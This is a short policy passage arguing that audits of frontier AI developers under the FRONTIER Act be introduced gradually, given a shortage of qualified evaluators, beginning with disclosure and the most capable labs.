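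The shortage of evaluators is a good reason to introduce a mandate gradually. If a law required an audit of every covered company next month, people who had never done an audit would carry out many of them. But without a mandate, the field could take a long time to mature, since few people train for work that nobody has to buy. A commentary in Fortune (2026) argues that the FRONTIER Act would create a market for independent verification and attract engineers, auditors and eventually insurers. Lawmakers could begin with disclosure, then require audits of the two or three companies with the most capable models, and extend the requirement to other companies as inspectors found enough evaluators whose work was reliable.
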